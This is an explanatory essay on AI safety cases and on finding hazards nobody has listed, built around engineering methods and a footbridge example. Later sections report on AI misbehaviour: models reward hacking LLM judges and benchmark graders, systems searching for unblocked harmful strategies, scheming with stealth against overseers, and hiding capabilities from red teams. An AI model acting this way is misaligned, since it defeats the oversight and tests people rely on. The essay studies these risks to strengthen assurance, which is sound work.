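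Aviation accident records support the same conclusion. In *Where AI Assurance Might Go Wrong*, Bloomfield and Rushby (2024) distinguish between checking that a system meets its safety requirements and checking that those requirements deal with all the hazards. They say that no modern aircraft accident has resulted from a failure of the first check, even though engineers use fairly elementary techniques for it, such as code reviews and testing. Investigators have attributed all of the accidents to failures of the second check. Before the Boeing 737 MAX crashes, for example, nobody had dealt properly with the possibility that a single faulty sensor could make the flight-control software respond to false readings.

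### Rivals that nobody has thought of

In *Exceeding Our Grasp* (2006), the philosopher of science Kyle Stanford set out the problem of possibilities that nobody has conceived of yet. Nobody can point out such a possibility, whereas a mechanic who forgets the ignition system will recognise it as soon as somebody mentions it.

Scientists often support a theory about things they can't observe by ruling out its rivals. Stanford points out that this supports the surviving theory only if the true one was among the candidates, and he argues from history that it often was not. Darwin, Galton and Weismann each defended a theory of heredity without conceiving of alternatives that the evidence of the time supported just as well and that later biologists accepted. Stanford sees no reason to think that today's scientists are in a better position when they theorise about equally remote parts of nature.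 He still accepts elimination where people have good grounds for believing that they have exhausted the options.

Ruling out known explanations can raise the probability of an unknown one. Suppose a doctor thinks that three diseases could explain a fever. She gives each of them 30% and keeps 10% for "something else". A test then rules out two of the diseases and has no bearing on "something else". That leaves 30 points for the third disease and 10 for "something else", so the third disease is now 75% likely and "something else" has risen from 10% to 25%. If she had kept nothing for "something else", she would now be certain of the third disease.

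Blocking a route to harm has a similar effect to ruling out an explanation, although it removes a danger instead. The unlisted routes then make up a larger share of the remaining risk, as with the stronger railings on the footbridge.

In 2011, the philosopher Michael Devitt agreed with Stanford that scientists have often missed good alternatives, but argued that their methods and instruments have improved so much that past failures are poor evidence about the present. Stanford has since answered that peer review and competition for grants may make modern scientists more conservative than Darwin's contemporaries were, and so less likely to explore strange ideas.

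Devitt's reply works well for footbridges but less well for AI. Engineers have recorded for centuries why bridges fall down, so they can base a list of the ways a bridge can fail on long experience. Lee, Zhu and colleagues (2026), in *A Structured Approach to Safety Case Construction for AI Systems*, observe that traditional safety cases depend on engineers having analysed all the hazards of a system that they designed to a precise specification. AI developers find out what a model can do after training it, and further training or new tools may change what it can do.

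### Nimrod XV230

On 2 September 2006, a Royal Air Force patrol aircraft, Nimrod XV230, caught fire over Afghanistan shortly after refuelling in the air. All 14 people on board died. Charles Haddon-Cave, a barrister, led an independent review and published *The Nimrod Review* in October 2009. He concluded that fuel had most probably overflowed from a tank during refuelling, collected in a bay beside the wing and touched a duct carrying very hot air from the engines. The duct and the fuel system had been close together for decades.

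The Nimrod had a safety case, most of which its manufacturer, BAE Systems, had prepared only a few years earlier for the Ministry of Defence. The defence company QinetiQ was the independent adviser. The compilers had listed a fire in that bay as a hazard and rated the risk as tolerable, but nobody had worked out how fuel would reach the duct or how hot the duct would be when it did. Haddon-Cave also found that BAE Systems had left about 40% of the hazards open and another 30% unclassified when it handed over its work. The project still went forward as if the work was essentially complete.

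He traced much of this to an assumption, shared by nearly everyone involved, that the Nimrod was "safe anyway" because it had flown for over 30 years. They thought the safety case only had to document that. People who assume an aircraft is safe have little reason to search it for places where fuel could reach something hot.

Thirty years of flying was weak evidence that the hazard did not exist, because the record would have looked much the same either way. An aircraft with this fault could easily fly for 30 years if the fuel seldom overflowed and seldom reached the duct. The RAF had also added air-to-air refuelling only in 1982, so earlier flights could not have revealed a danger that came with it.

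Haddon-Cave wanted to replace safety cases with "risk cases", partly because the name would remind authors to look for danger. According to Feakins and colleagues, the Ministry of Defence considered risk cases and rejected them. A new name alone would probably have achieved little, since a team can write a risk case as complacently as a safety case.

Barrett and colleagues worry that developers who write safety cases for their own AI systems will reason toward a particular answer rather than an accurate one, which psychologists call motivated reasoning. Without intending to mislead anybody, such a developer might test a model's hacking ability on a task where the ability is unlikely to show.

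### When developers look and find nothing

AI developers can make a similar mistake. Feakins and colleagues object that AI safety cases concentrate on the moment of release and infer safety from the developer's failure to find anything wrong at that point. They want safety cases to include earlier decisions as well, such as what to leave out of the training data.

A clean test result is weak evidence of safety if a dangerous system would probably have produced one too, and there may be no test at all for a route that nobody has thought of. Feakins and colleagues are a little unfair to the literature because, as they acknowledge, some of it discusses earlier stages.

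Their alternative follows ordinary risk management. The developer first describes the system and its setting and identifies the hazards. It then removes each hazard if it can, and otherwise makes the hazard less likely or its consequences less severe. Finally, someone with the authority to accept the remaining risk decides whether to do so. This process continues until the system goes out of use, with the hazards and the work still to do on each recorded in a regularly updated hazard log.

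This gives developers many more chances to notice a missing hazard, but doesn't ensure that they will. Feakins and colleagues illustrate their approach with a diagram whose top-level claim is that a frontier AI system does not lead to catastrophic impact. To support this claim, the diagram addresses two hazards. The model could help somebody make chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapons, or it could be deceptively aligned, behaving well during training while pursuing different goals. They offer the diagram only as a basic example, but as it stands, the argument also needs the premise that there are no other paths to catastrophe. They also admit that it is unclear which hazards frontier AI developers should be identifying.

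### Guide words and control structures

Industries that cannot rely on people happening to think of hazards have developed procedures for finding them. These mostly work by making people ask questions they would otherwise skip.

The British chemical company ICI developed HAZOP, short for "hazard and operability study", in the 1960s. A small team goes through the drawings of a plant one section at a time and writes down what the designers intend each section to do, for example that liquid flows through a pipe at a certain rate. The team then combines each quantity, such as flow, with a fixed set of guide words, including "no", "more", "less", "reverse" and "as well as". Each combination is a possible deviation, such as "reverse flow", and the team asks what could cause it, what would follow and what would prevent it.

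The engineer with the footbridge could do the same for the flow of people at the stairs:

| Guide word | Deviation | Possible cause |
|---|---|---|
| No | Nobody can get down the stairs | Somebody has fallen |
| More | People arrive faster than the stairs can take them | The fireworks end and everyone leaves at once |
| Reverse | People push back onto the bridge | It starts to rain, or a child is missing |
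| As well as | There is something on the stairs besides walkers | A man is selling balloons |

The crush she overlooked appears in the first two rows. Finding it took no special insight, but she had to treat the stairs as a section of the bridge and the flow of people as a quantity to examine. HAZOP's results depend on these choices. When London's Millennium Bridge opened in June 2000, it swayed alarmingly because walkers adjusted their steps to its slight sideways movements. The bridge codes of the time did not cover this effect, and a team that listed only vertical forces could have applied every guide word without finding it. HAZOP also looks for departures from what the designers intended, so it is less likely to catch harm from a plant that is working as intended.

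STPA, or System-Theoretic Process Analysis, starts from the question of who or what controls the system. Nancy Leveson, an engineer at MIT, developed it because many modern accidents happen without any component breaking. She and John Thomas set out four steps in their *STPA Handbook* (2018):

1. Decide which losses matter and which states of the system could lead to them.
2. Draw the control structure, showing who or what gives commands to whom, and what information comes back.
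3. For each command, ask when it would be dangerous to give it, to withhold it, to give it too early or too late, or to stop it too soon or continue it too long.
4. Work out why a controller might do any of these things.

On festival day, a steward at the gate controls the crowd. It would be dangerous if he failed to close the gate when the bridge was full. The fourth step asks why he might fail, and one answer is that he can't see the stairs from where he stands. In that case nothing has broken, and the steward may be doing his job well. The town could fix this with a second steward and a radio.

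STPA would also have helped with the invented cyber safety case, which included a promise to take a model offline within seven days. To draw the control structure, the authors would have had to ask who orders the shutdown and what that person needs to know first. The diagram would then have included the executive who came back from a long weekend.

The method depends on the diagram just as HAZOP depends on its list of sections. If the authors leave out a controller, or a channel through which one part of the system influences another, they will not analyse it. Bloomfield and Rushby say that a common cause of failure in complex systems is drawing the boundary too narrowly, around the equipment or the algorithm, and forgetting the people and organisations that deliver the service. New safety measures can also bring new hazards. Their example is a fire suppression system in an aircraft's electronics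 bay, which can itself fail, so the analysis has to be repeated.

Leveson and Thomas report that in every comparison they know of, STPA found all the scenarios that older methods found and many more, often ones that involve software. In a few cases, the system had already had an accident that the analysts did not know about, and only those who used STPA found its cause. These results are impressive, but Leveson invented STPA and may be biased towards it.

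A comparison by Sulaman and colleagues, published in the *Software Quality Journal*, had more even results. They applied STPA and an older method, failure mode and effects analysis, to the same system for preventing car collisions. Analysts using the older method ask how each component could fail. Both methods found hazards of every type in the study, but STPA found more software errors, while the older method found more component failures. The study covered only one system, but the result suggests using more than one method, since each found hazards that the other missed. Neither comparison can show how many hazards all the methods missed.

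Bloomfield, Fletcher and colleagues (2021), who wrote safety case templates for autonomous vehicles, include HAZOP and STPA among the suitable techniques. In their template, the author claims that the analysis identified all "credible" causes of harm, and justifies leaving out any cause as too unlikely. They list "completeness of analysis is difficult to justify" as a standard doubt about this claim. They suggest involving a wide range of qualified people and running simulations, which would make the claim more believable but wouldn't prove it.

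General-purpose AI makes these methods harder to use. A HAZOP team needs to know what each part of a system is for, and nobody knows this for most of the inside of a large language model. Bloomfield and Rushby add that the developer often doesn't know where customers will use the model or which other components will surround it. They conclude that whoever builds the final application must do much of the hazard analysis. A developer can still apply either method to the arrangements around a model, such as who sees the alarms and who can revoke its access.

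### Treating every doubt as something to eliminate

Analysts use HAZOP and STPA to look for hazards in the system, and eliminative argumentation to look for reasons to doubt the safety argument. John Goodenough, Charles Weinstock and Ari Klein, of Carnegie Mellon University, developed eliminative argumentation and described it fully in *Eliminative Argumentation* (2015). Assurance 2.0 borrows the idea by having authors look for such reasons, called defeaters.

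One of their examples is the claim that a light will come on when somebody flips the switch. The author asks what could make this false. The bulb may be defective, there may be no power, or the switch may not be connected. The author then needs evidence to eliminate each doubt. For example, the author might test the bulb in another lamp, and must then ask what could be wrong with that test and with the inference from its result to the claim. This continues until every remaining doubt is either negligible or openly acknowledged as unresolved.

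Confidence in the claim depends on how many of the three known doubts the author has eliminated, and ranges from 0 out of 3 to 3 out of 3. Goodenough, Weinstock and Klein call this Baconian confidence, after the philosopher Francis Bacon. It isn't a probability. A claim at 2 out of 3 is not 67% likely to be true, because the remaining doubt could be one that people already know is justified, such as a blown fuse.

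This way of counting can lower the score even when the author's understanding of the light improves. If the author has removed all three doubts and a colleague then thinks of a fourth, that the wire inside the wall is broken, the score drops from 3 out of 3 to 3 out of 4. An author who stops at one doubt and removes it gets a perfect score. The score is useful for tracking progress on a given list, but it would be a mistake to compare two safety cases by it or to reward a team for a high one.

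The method makes the author write down the completeness premise, in this example as a doubt about whether the light could fail for some other reason. But the evidence to remove that doubt has to come from elsewhere, such as a hazard analysis.

Another unsettled question is how much confidence an author should gain from eliminating a doubt. Goodenough, Weinstock and Klein hold that confidence grows as doubts are eliminated. Barrett and colleagues leave open whether removing a doubt adds confidence or only restores what the author had before thinking of it. The answer probably depends on how the doubt came up. An author learns more about the argument by answering a hostile expert's best objection than by refuting an objection invented for that purpose.

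### Opponents and checklists

Barrett and colleagues want that hostile expert to be part of the process. They compare the developers of a safety case to a defence lawyer, who is supposed to be partial, and say that somebody else should act as prosecutor. In their procedure, a team with varied backgrounds first attacks its own argument in regular sessions. One exercise is the pre-mortem, in which people imagine that the safety case has failed and ask what the most likely reason was. Colleagues who did not work on the case then look for further doubts, and finally outsiders do, as reviewers have done for a safety case published by Google DeepMind. The team revises the argument after each stage.

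In one example they give, outside reviewers found that a missile defence system could launch a missile by accident. A person involved in the review thought the reviewers found this partly because they had no strong wish to confirm that the system was safe.

Barrett and colleagues expect the two sides' biases to largely cancel out. This seems right for biases that come from wanting a particular answer, but less convincing for blind spots. A developer and a reviewer who have read the same papers will tend to overlook the same things, even if they disagree about the conclusion. The mechanics in the fault-tree study had blind spots even though they had no reason to defend the car. An opponent with different training may therefore be more useful than one with a stronger motive.

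Barrett and colleagues also offer a checklist of 19 questions in four groups: errors of reasoning, uncertainty about the future, incompleteness and cognitive biases. Some of the questions are specific about where to look. One is whether a safety case's authors have considered how the AI system interacts with the infrastructure around it. Another is whether they have looked beyond the risks that come to mind first. Here Barrett and colleagues suggest including at least one threat that nobody in the literature is discussing, which is a good rule because it is possible to check whether a team has followed it.

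Other questions are too easy to satisfy. One asks whether the authors have acknowledged that some risks are inherently unpredictable, which any team can do in a sentence. The suggested response is more demanding because it includes a plan for monitoring unforeseen risks. A checklist, like a fault tree, directs attention to what is on it. A team that has answered 19 questions may feel that it has finished, and a twentieth will then seem less urgent than it would to a team starting with a blank page.

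### Looking for any story in which it fails

In *My research methodology* (2021), Paul Christiano, founder of the AI safety organisation Alignment Research Center, describes a method he uses that doesn't require a finished system. He proposes an algorithm for training an AI system to do what its developers want, then tries to tell a plausible story in which the algorithm produces a system that deliberately works against them. If he can, he changes the algorithm or drops it and starts again.

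The story has to fit what we know, even if it is unlikely, and it should be specific about what the system learns and why training would lead there. Engineering teams normally estimate how often each failure occurs and ignore the rarest. Christiano's rule avoids such estimates, and the fault-tree experiments are a good reason to avoid them. The rule also saves time, since he can discard an idea in an afternoon instead of training a model to find out whether it works.

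Christiano, Ajeya Cotra and Mark Xu applied the method in *Eliciting Latent Knowledge* (2021). They imagine an AI system that guards a diamond in a vault and predicts what the cameras will show. The developers want to train it to answer honestly when they ask whether the diamond is still there, and could reward it for correct answers in cases where they know the truth. This proposal fails if the system instead learns to give the answer that a person watching the cameras would believe. That answer is also correct in every case the developers can check, and differs from the honest one only when somebody has fooled the cameras.

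The Alignment Research Center later offered prizes for better proposals. It received 197 entries and awarded 32 prizes, but nobody solved the problem in the worst case. Two people working at a whiteboard can evidently find many flaws this way.

The method will reject some algorithms that would have worked well, because a story can be plausible and still never happen. If nobody can think of a story, the algorithm may be safe, or people may have missed one. In addition, Christiano's standard applies to an algorithm on paper, while a safety case also has to cover the computers the algorithm runs on and the people who operate the system.

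### When may a search stop?

All of these methods eventually stop finding new hazards. In the process that Bloomfield and Rushby describe, engineers identify hazards, add safety requirements, check whether the requirements create new hazards and repeat until the list stabilises. A stable list is a sensible minimum, but it is not enough by itself, because the list also stabilises when the team is tired or its members all think alike.

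How much an empty search should reassure us depends on its chance of finding a missing route if there is one. Suppose the town thinks there is a 30% chance that the engineer's list lacks an important route. A reviewer who would find such a route 60% of the time looks and finds nothing. By Bayes' rule, the chance that a route is missing becomes:

(0.30 × 0.40) / (0.30 × 0.40 + 0.70) = 0.12 / 0.82 ≈ 15%

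If a second reviewer who is just as good but has different blind spots also finds nothing, the chance of a missing route falls to about 6%. If the second reviewer has exactly the same blind spots as the first, the chance stays at 15%, and the town has paid for a review that gave it no new information. A reviewer who would find a missing route only 10% of the time, and who found nothing, would have lowered the original 30% to just 28%.

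The town needs evidence for the 60%, and one way to get it is to copy the fault-tree experiment. The town would remove a known route from the list, give the shortened list to reviewers who have not seen the original, and count how many notice the omission. This test probably overestimates the reviewers' ability, because a route that somebody has already found is likely to be easier to find than one that everybody has missed. Even so, a team that fails to notice the removed route should not be certifying that a list is complete.

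Two independent searches also allow a rough estimate of how many routes both missed. Biologists use the same method to estimate the number of fish in a lake. Say one team finds 12 routes, another finds 10, and 8 of these are on both lists. The second team found 8 of the first team's 12, or two-thirds. If it found two-thirds of all routes, there are 15 in total. The teams have found 14 different routes between them, so about one is still missing. The calculation assumes that the teams work independently and that every route is equally easy to find. In practice, both teams will find the obvious routes and miss the obscure ones, which makes the overlap too large and the estimated total too low. The method is therefore better at showing that a search should continue than at showing that it can stop. If the two lists had only three routes in common, the estimated total would be 40, of which the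 teams would have found 19, and it would be too early to approve the safety case.

Decisions usually have deadlines, so the search for routes to harm has to end. A team can reasonably stop when several people with different training and methods, all motivated to find new routes, have found none, and more searching of the same kind would hardly change the estimate. It should seek more of these searches when the stakes are higher. Bloomfield and colleagues propose that qualified people review the analysis again at fixed points after deployment, using reports of incidents and accidents. In the festival example, the town would ask the stewards afterwards where the crowd got stuck.

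## Why does it matter that the system can search for routes itself?

If an engineer overlooks a loose railing post on a footbridge, someone in a festival crowd gets hurt only if people happen to lean on it, and they may never do so because they aren't looking for weak points. A boy who wants to get onto the bridge after the steward has locked the gate does look for them. He tries the gate, walks along the fence and climbs over where it is lowest, so one low stretch is enough to let him in, however high the rest of the fence is.

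When parts fail at random, an overlooked route to harm matters in proportion to how often those failures follow it. But when a system can search for routes and choose among them, even a route that random failures would rarely follow matters if the system can find it and rates it above the alternatives.

Suppose there are 1,000 ways to get a good mark in a test without doing the work, and the examiners have blocked 990 of them. The table shows how often three students would succeed in cheating, assuming each would rather take any open shortcut than do the work.

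| How the cheat chooses | 10 shortcuts open | 1 shortcut open |
|---|---|---|
| Picks one of the 1,000 at random | 1% | 0.1% |
| Examines 100 at random and takes the best open one | 65% | 10% |
| Examines all 1,000 and takes the best open one | 100% | 100% |

Suppose ten of 1,000 shortcuts are still open and a developer blocks nine of them. A cheat who picks a shortcut at random is now 90% less likely to succeed, but one who examines all 1,000 will still find the one left open. Real systems can't examine everything, so blocking more routes does make them safer. However, a more capable system examines more options, so the same blocks give less protection against it.

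This changes the earlier footbridge calculation, which used a 2% chance of harm if the engineer's list was incomplete, because most overlooked routes would cause no harm on the day. If something were searching for the gap and had an even chance of finding and using it, the same 5% chance that the list was incomplete would give a total risk of about one in 40 instead of one in 900.

For decades, computer security has dealt with opponents who search for weaknesses. Anderson and Needham, in *Programming Satan's Computer*, contrast ordinary programming, where things go wrong by accident, with programming a computer whose answers are "subtly and maliciously wrong at the most inconvenient possible moment". In one of their examples, the designers of an electricity meter that ran on prepaid tokens protected the amount of credit on each token but not the tariff, so a forger could set the price to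 a fraction of a cent per kilowatt hour and keep a meter running almost for ever. Accidental damage to a token would hardly ever have produced such a tariff, so a test for random faults could have run for years without revealing the problem.

Expert readers can miss such gaps too. Denning and Sacco published a three-message procedure for sharing secret keys in 1981, but nobody noticed until 1994 that the recipient of a key could use it to pose as the sender. An opponent who finds a gap like this can also use it repeatedly. Schneier's *Foreword to Security Engineering by Ross Anderson* describes an adversary who makes things fail "again and again", which random faults don't tend to do.

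### The nearest unblocked strategy

When a system can search for routes itself, blocking one may lead it to the next. Arbital's *Nearest unblocked strategy*, an entry in an online encyclopaedia, illustrates this with an imaginary AI system whose goal is to make people happy. At first it tells jokes and takes out the rubbish. As it becomes more capable, it plans to give people heroin. The programmers add a penalty for that, so it plans to give them cocaine. They penalise every drug on the list of banned substances, so it plans to invent a new one. Later it considers paying humans to hand out the drugs, and then running an advertising campaign.

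The argument behind the story has six steps:

1. The system chooses whichever option best serves some outcome, and option X comes out on top.
2. The developers see that X is harmful and penalise it.
3. The system still prefers the outcome that put X on top.
4. Other harmful options lead to the same outcome, and the penalty does not cover all of them.
5. The system can find one of these and rates it above every harmless option.
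6. Therefore, the system chooses another harmful option.

The new option will often resemble X, because a small change to X is likely to preserve whatever made it attractive. But the conclusion does not depend on this resemblance, and the best option left after the developers block X may look nothing like it.

A penalty may also seem to have solved a problem that it has only suppressed for now. In Arbital's story, the system goes back to taking out the rubbish after the last penalty, but the trouble returns when it becomes capable enough to find a new route. Eliezer Yudkowsky likewise writes in an essay for the research institute MIRI that a problem suppressed by a first patch may come back at a higher level of capability.

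The argument fails if any of its conditions fails. The fourth step fails in noughts and crosses, where a programmer who wants to keep a system out of the centre can check all nine squares and see that no other square is equivalent. Chess has too many positions to check, but its programmers can define exactly what counts as a win, so they don't have to keep adding penalties for bad ways of winning. Programmers can't check every possibility or define success exactly when the goal is something like human happiness.

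A commenter on Arbital's page, addressed as Paul in the reply, doubts that the first step will apply. He thinks a system that maximises a fixed goal, minus a list of penalties, is so obviously unworkable that sensible people will build something else. The reply is that advanced systems will probably end up searching for the best of many options, whatever their designers intended. Neither side offers evidence, and the answer may depend on the design.

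The third step fails if training changes what the system aims at. A boy who has lost interest in the bridge will not look for the low stretch of fence. This objection has some force for language models, because a penalty during training changes the model itself and might change its aims as well as its actions. The developers would then have to show whether the model's aims had changed or only its actions. But a model that has stopped wanting the outcome can behave identically in every test to one that has only learned to avoid the penalised acts. According to MIRI's essay, nobody has a general method for giving a system a particular inner property or for verifying that the system has it.

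Even when this kind of training succeeds, the result depends on rewarding the right thing. *Perils of under- vs over-sculpting AGI desires*, which is about a hypothetical brain-like AI, argues that training can fit a system's motivations to the reward too closely, so that the system pursues whatever is rewarded, including what is rewarded by mistake. So the third step fails safely only if the new aim is good.

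### The evolved radio

A selection process needs no understanding to find a route that its designers overlooked. *The Evolved Radio and its Implications* (Bird and Layzell, 2002) describes an experiment in which Layzell tried to evolve an oscillator, a circuit whose output rises and falls at a steady rate. He wanted it to oscillate 25,000 times a second without the capacitors that engineers normally use to set the rate. A computer connected ten transistors in different ways on a circuit board, measured and scored each circuit's output, and bred new circuits from those with the highest scores.

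The score was meant to reward a strong, steady output at the right frequency. But randomly connected transistors almost never oscillate, so at first there was nothing to select. Layzell therefore also rewarded a strong output signal, even if it was only noise.

Ten of the 20 runs produced a working oscillator. Some other circuits scored well but did not oscillate stably when he examined them. They were amplifying radio signals from computers in the laboratory, and these signals stayed steady enough during the two-millisecond measurement to earn a good score. The metal tracks on the circuit board served as the aerial.

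Layzell had treated the tracks as wiring, without allowing for the radio waves they also pick up. He had considered one stray signal, the 50-hertz hum of the British mains, so frequencies of 60 hertz or less did not count towards the score. This rule excluded the hum but not the radio signals.

The circuits depended on their surroundings in other ways. Some stopped oscillating when somebody unplugged a soldering iron on a nearby bench. Others worked only while connected to the oscilloscope measuring them. When the researchers simulated a successful circuit with all the stray electrical effects they expected, it did not oscillate.

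Bird and Layzell conclude that a simulation could not have produced the radio, because people simulate only what they think is relevant. The same limit applies to any hazard analysis that works from a drawing of the system. But they deliberately left the circuits free to use anything in the room, so their experiment does not show how often a more constrained process would find something comparable.

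### Which loophole does a language model find?

The equivalent in AI training is reward hacking, where a model earns its reward through a flaw in the measure of success. In *Which Loopholes Get Found?*, Lyu, Zhao and Qin (2026) tested whether they could predict which flaw a model would exploit first. They used reinforcement learning to train a small language model on maths problems, with another language model judging its answers. Such judges sometimes accept nonsense as correct, for example a single bracket or the words "Thought process:" with nothing after them.

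Before training, the researchers measured how often the model produced each of 14 such patterns and how often the judge accepted it. They multiplied the two rates to get the pattern's "exposure". Suppose a model produces one pattern in 4% of its answers and the judge accepts it 30% of the time. Its exposure is 1.2%, or about three rewarded answers in each training step of 256 answers. A second pattern, which the judge accepts 90% of the time but the model produces in only 0.3% of its answers, is rewarded less than once per step, so it is the smaller danger even though the judge is worse at rejecting it.

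On its own, the model produced these patterns only 19 times in 174,760 answers, so the researchers added them at different rates in a preliminary round of training. They then ran 36 main experiments with seven judges, and the model came to exploit a pattern in 12 of them. In all 12, the pattern it exploited first had the highest exposure. That pattern was also the one the judge accepted most often in only six of the 12, so a reviewer who examined the judge alone would have named the wrong loophole half the time.

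They then repeated four of the runs, using a rule to block one pattern in each. In two, they blocked the pattern that had won before. The model exploited another one instead, and the block delayed the first exploitation by only 10 of 300 steps in one run and 20 in the other. In the other two, they blocked the pattern that the judge accepted most readily, and the pattern that had won before won again.

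Thorough blocking worked. One judge accepted each of the 14 patterns on at most 0.4% of the problems, and no model exploited it. A judge's general accuracy was a poorer predictor of whether models would exploit it. Models exploited the more accurate of two related judges in all three runs on hard problems, but exploited the less accurate judge in only one run.

Exploitation occurred only on hard problems. The training method compares eight answers to the same problem and reinforces those that score better than the rest. When honest answers seldom succeed, a nonsense answer that is accepted scores well above the others, and here it carried about 2.6 times as much weight as on easy problems. How strongly training reinforces a shortcut therefore depends partly on how hard the problem is to solve honestly.

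The study used one small model, and three control runs without planted patterns showed no exploitation. The study is good evidence about which loophole a model finds first, but not about how often models find loopholes in ordinary training.

*Reward Hacking Benchmark* (Thaman, 2026) tested 13 much larger models from four companies, though newer models have since overtaken them all. The models worked on tasks with several steps, such as analysing logs, in an environment that happened to offer shortcuts. Depending on the model, they took a shortcut in 0% to 13.9% of cases. All 13 did so more often when Thaman made the honest work harder and left the shortcuts unchanged. Two models that took no shortcuts on the standard tasks took some on the harder ones (1.8% and 1.2%), although each increase is too small to mean much by itself. Where the models' reasoning was visible, 72% of the episodes included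 an explicit justification, often that the shortcut would save time. A model can evidently search for loopholes without any hostile purpose.

The highest rate came from a DeepSeek model trained mainly by reinforcement learning. A related model with the same architecture and early training, but different later training, had a rate of 0.6%. *EvalSafetyGap* (2026), a survey of such evaluations, treats this comparison as suggestive evidence about one family of models. That seems right, because the two models differed in more than reinforcement learning.

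Thaman also found that simple security measures, such as moving the grader's files out of reach, cut the average exploit rate from 6.5% to 0.8% and hardly affected how often the models completed their tasks. Blocking worked much better here than in Lyu and colleagues' experiment, where it led to a delay of 10 or 20 steps. The amount of search may explain part of the difference. Thaman's models had 15 minutes for each task, and nobody trained them against the new measures. Lyu and colleagues' model produced 76,800 answers in each run with the block in place, and training reinforced whatever still earned a reward. A block that holds during a test may therefore fail if the developer later trains the model against it. Thaman expects the benefit to shrink as models improve, and notes that the measured rates omit any exploits that went undetected.

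### A red team that only has to keep up

If a system can search for routes to harm, the people testing it need to find routes about as well as the system and its users can, but they need not find every route. In *Safety Cases*, Clymer, Gabrieli and colleagues (2024) build this idea into inability arguments, their term for arguments that an AI system is safe because it lacks a capability that the harm requires.

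The argument begins with a red team, a group assigned to attack the system, listing strategies by which the system or its users could cause the harm. The red team then designs harmless "proxy tasks" that the system could do if it could carry out those strategies, and the developer shows that the system fails these tasks even after being trained on them. Clymer and colleagues accept that "red teams will inevitably miss threat vectors", so they require only that the red team be "sufficiently competitive" with the users and the system at finding strategies.

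This premise is weaker than the completeness premise. For example, on a scale from 0 to 100, the easiest strategy the red team found might require a skill of 60, while the system has a skill of 40. The red team may have overlooked dozens of strategies, but they matter only if one of them requires 40 or less. The argument now depends on the premise that nobody will find a strategy at least 20 points easier than the red team's easiest one.

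Clymer and colleagues call this gap a margin of safety. Nobody has such a scale, so they suggest estimating the gap by testing the system on easier versions of the dangerous tasks. The margin can shrink after the test because people keep inventing better scaffolding, the software that lets a model use tools or work in stages. The developer can monitor this progress and withdraw the model if necessary, but withdrawal works only if nobody has stolen a copy.

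Whether a red team is competitive also depends on how hard its opponents try. Twenty people working full time for 12 weeks put in 9,600 hours. If a million users each spend one minute trying to get around a model's safeguards, they put in nearly 17,000 hours. Most of those attempts will be clumsy, but the red team can't assume that all of them will be. Clymer and colleagues therefore want developers to identify who might attack the system, what resources they have and how motivated they are. They also want at least as much expert effort to go into the case against the system as into the safety case.

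### When the system overtakes its testers

The system may become better than the red team at finding strategies. Clymer and colleagues suggest that developers rule this out by testing how well the system plans. This is reasonable if the system plans badly, but if it plans well, the test would cast doubt on the premise.

By then, the inability argument will probably have failed for another reason. Clymer and colleagues expect that a system able to automate half of all cognitive work would have some of the dangerous capabilities. Developers would then have to argue that containment and oversight stop the system from using those capabilities. This argument relies on the same kind of red team, which now looks for ways around the safeguards, so the premise becomes more important while also becoming harder to support.

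In his essay, Yudkowsky concludes that people cannot check such a system's options, because a powerful AI "searches parts of the option space we don't". He expects containment to work only for relatively weak systems. That may be too pessimistic while a system is only somewhat better than its testers. Testers can study the safeguards, switch them off one at a time and try again after every failure, whereas a system in use may get only one attempt, and a failed attempt may alert the people watching it. A red team could therefore keep up with a system that plans better than its members do, though nobody knows for how long.

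Developers can test the premise by asking the system to propose routes and comparing them with the red team's list. If it proposes a workable route that the red team missed, the red team was not competitive enough. If it proposes nothing new, the developers learn less, because an advanced system might hide what it can do.

AI red-teamers could close the gap in skill between the red team and the system. A copy of the system is as skilled as the original, but if the original has a reason to hide a route, the copy may too. An older, weaker model may be easier to trust, but it would again be less skilled than the system. Clymer and colleagues would let developers rely on an AI adviser's judgement about safety only after a separate argument that the adviser is trustworthy. Developers need a similar argument to rely on an AI red-teamer's report that it found nothing.

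An AI red-teamer as capable as the system may still look in the wrong places. In Lyu and colleagues' experiments, models with different habits exploited different patterns against the same judge, because each found what it already tended to produce. If this also holds for larger models, using several red-teamers with different training would reduce the risk of missing routes the system would find. At least one should be as similar to the system as possible.

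When an AI red-teamer reports a route to harm, people can test it in a safe setting and learn from the result without trusting the red-teamer. AI red-teamers are therefore much better at refuting a safety case than at supporting one.

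## What did outside reviewers find in a published AI safety case?

In May 2025, Mary Phuong and colleagues at Google DeepMind published *Evaluating Frontier Models for Stealth and Situational Awareness*, which contains a safety case for Gemini 2.5 Pro, one of the company's large language models. They concluded that the model could not cause severe harm by scheming, which means covertly pursuing aims that conflict with its developers' intentions. Few AI developers had published such an explicit safety case. In April 2026, a team of outsiders published a review of it.

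### DeepMind's argument

DeepMind did not try to show that the model's aims were good. It made an inability argument: a misaligned model would need two abilities to do severe harm, and this model did not have both. One is stealth, the ability to act without overseers noticing. The other is situational awareness, which covers knowing facts about AI models and how companies use and watch them, applying those facts to its own situation, and looking for more. The argument runs:

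1. To cause severe harm, a misaligned model would need both top human-level stealth and basic situational awareness.
2. Gemini 2.5 Pro lacks at least one of these.
3. Therefore, Gemini 2.5 Pro could not cause severe harm, even if it were misaligned.

This is valid. If the model could cause severe harm, it would have both abilities by the first premise, which contradicts the second.

The first premise is in effect a completeness premise, even though the argument doesn't list routes to harm. It covers every route, including those that nobody has thought of, so a single route that doesn't need both abilities makes it false. Perfect tests of the model's abilities would establish only the second premise, so the conclusion depends on whether DeepMind had good reasons for the first.

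For stealth, DeepMind compared the model to an employee. It argued that ordinary oversight has stopped all but the most skilled people from sabotaging the company, so a model under similar oversight would need to be as stealthy as those people. For situational awareness, it appealed to a consensus among experts. It supported the second premise with the model's results on five tests of stealth and eleven of situational awareness.

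### Four months of review

*Lessons from External Review of DeepMind's Scheming Inability Safety Case* (Barrett, Bloomfield, Campos Zabala and colleagues, 2026) describes a review of this argument. Six people each worked on it for about one day a week over three months, roughly four person-months in total. Stephen Barrett, whose earlier paper supplied the seven-day example, led the team, which included Robin Bloomfield. They judged DeepMind's case by the standard of Assurance 2.0. They had little contact with DeepMind, which clarified the top-level claim before they began and had a chance to comment on a draft near the end.

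Each reviewer first read the paper alone and wrote down their doubts, to avoid groupthink. These notes already contained many of the later findings. The team then examined the scope of the claim and checked the logic, with two people taking a branch each and criticising the other's work. They also modelled the whole system as 11 components, including memory, tools, monitors and the people who approve its work. DeepMind's tests mainly covered one of these components, the language model itself. The team then worked out its own routes to harm, weighed the evidence and built counter-cases.

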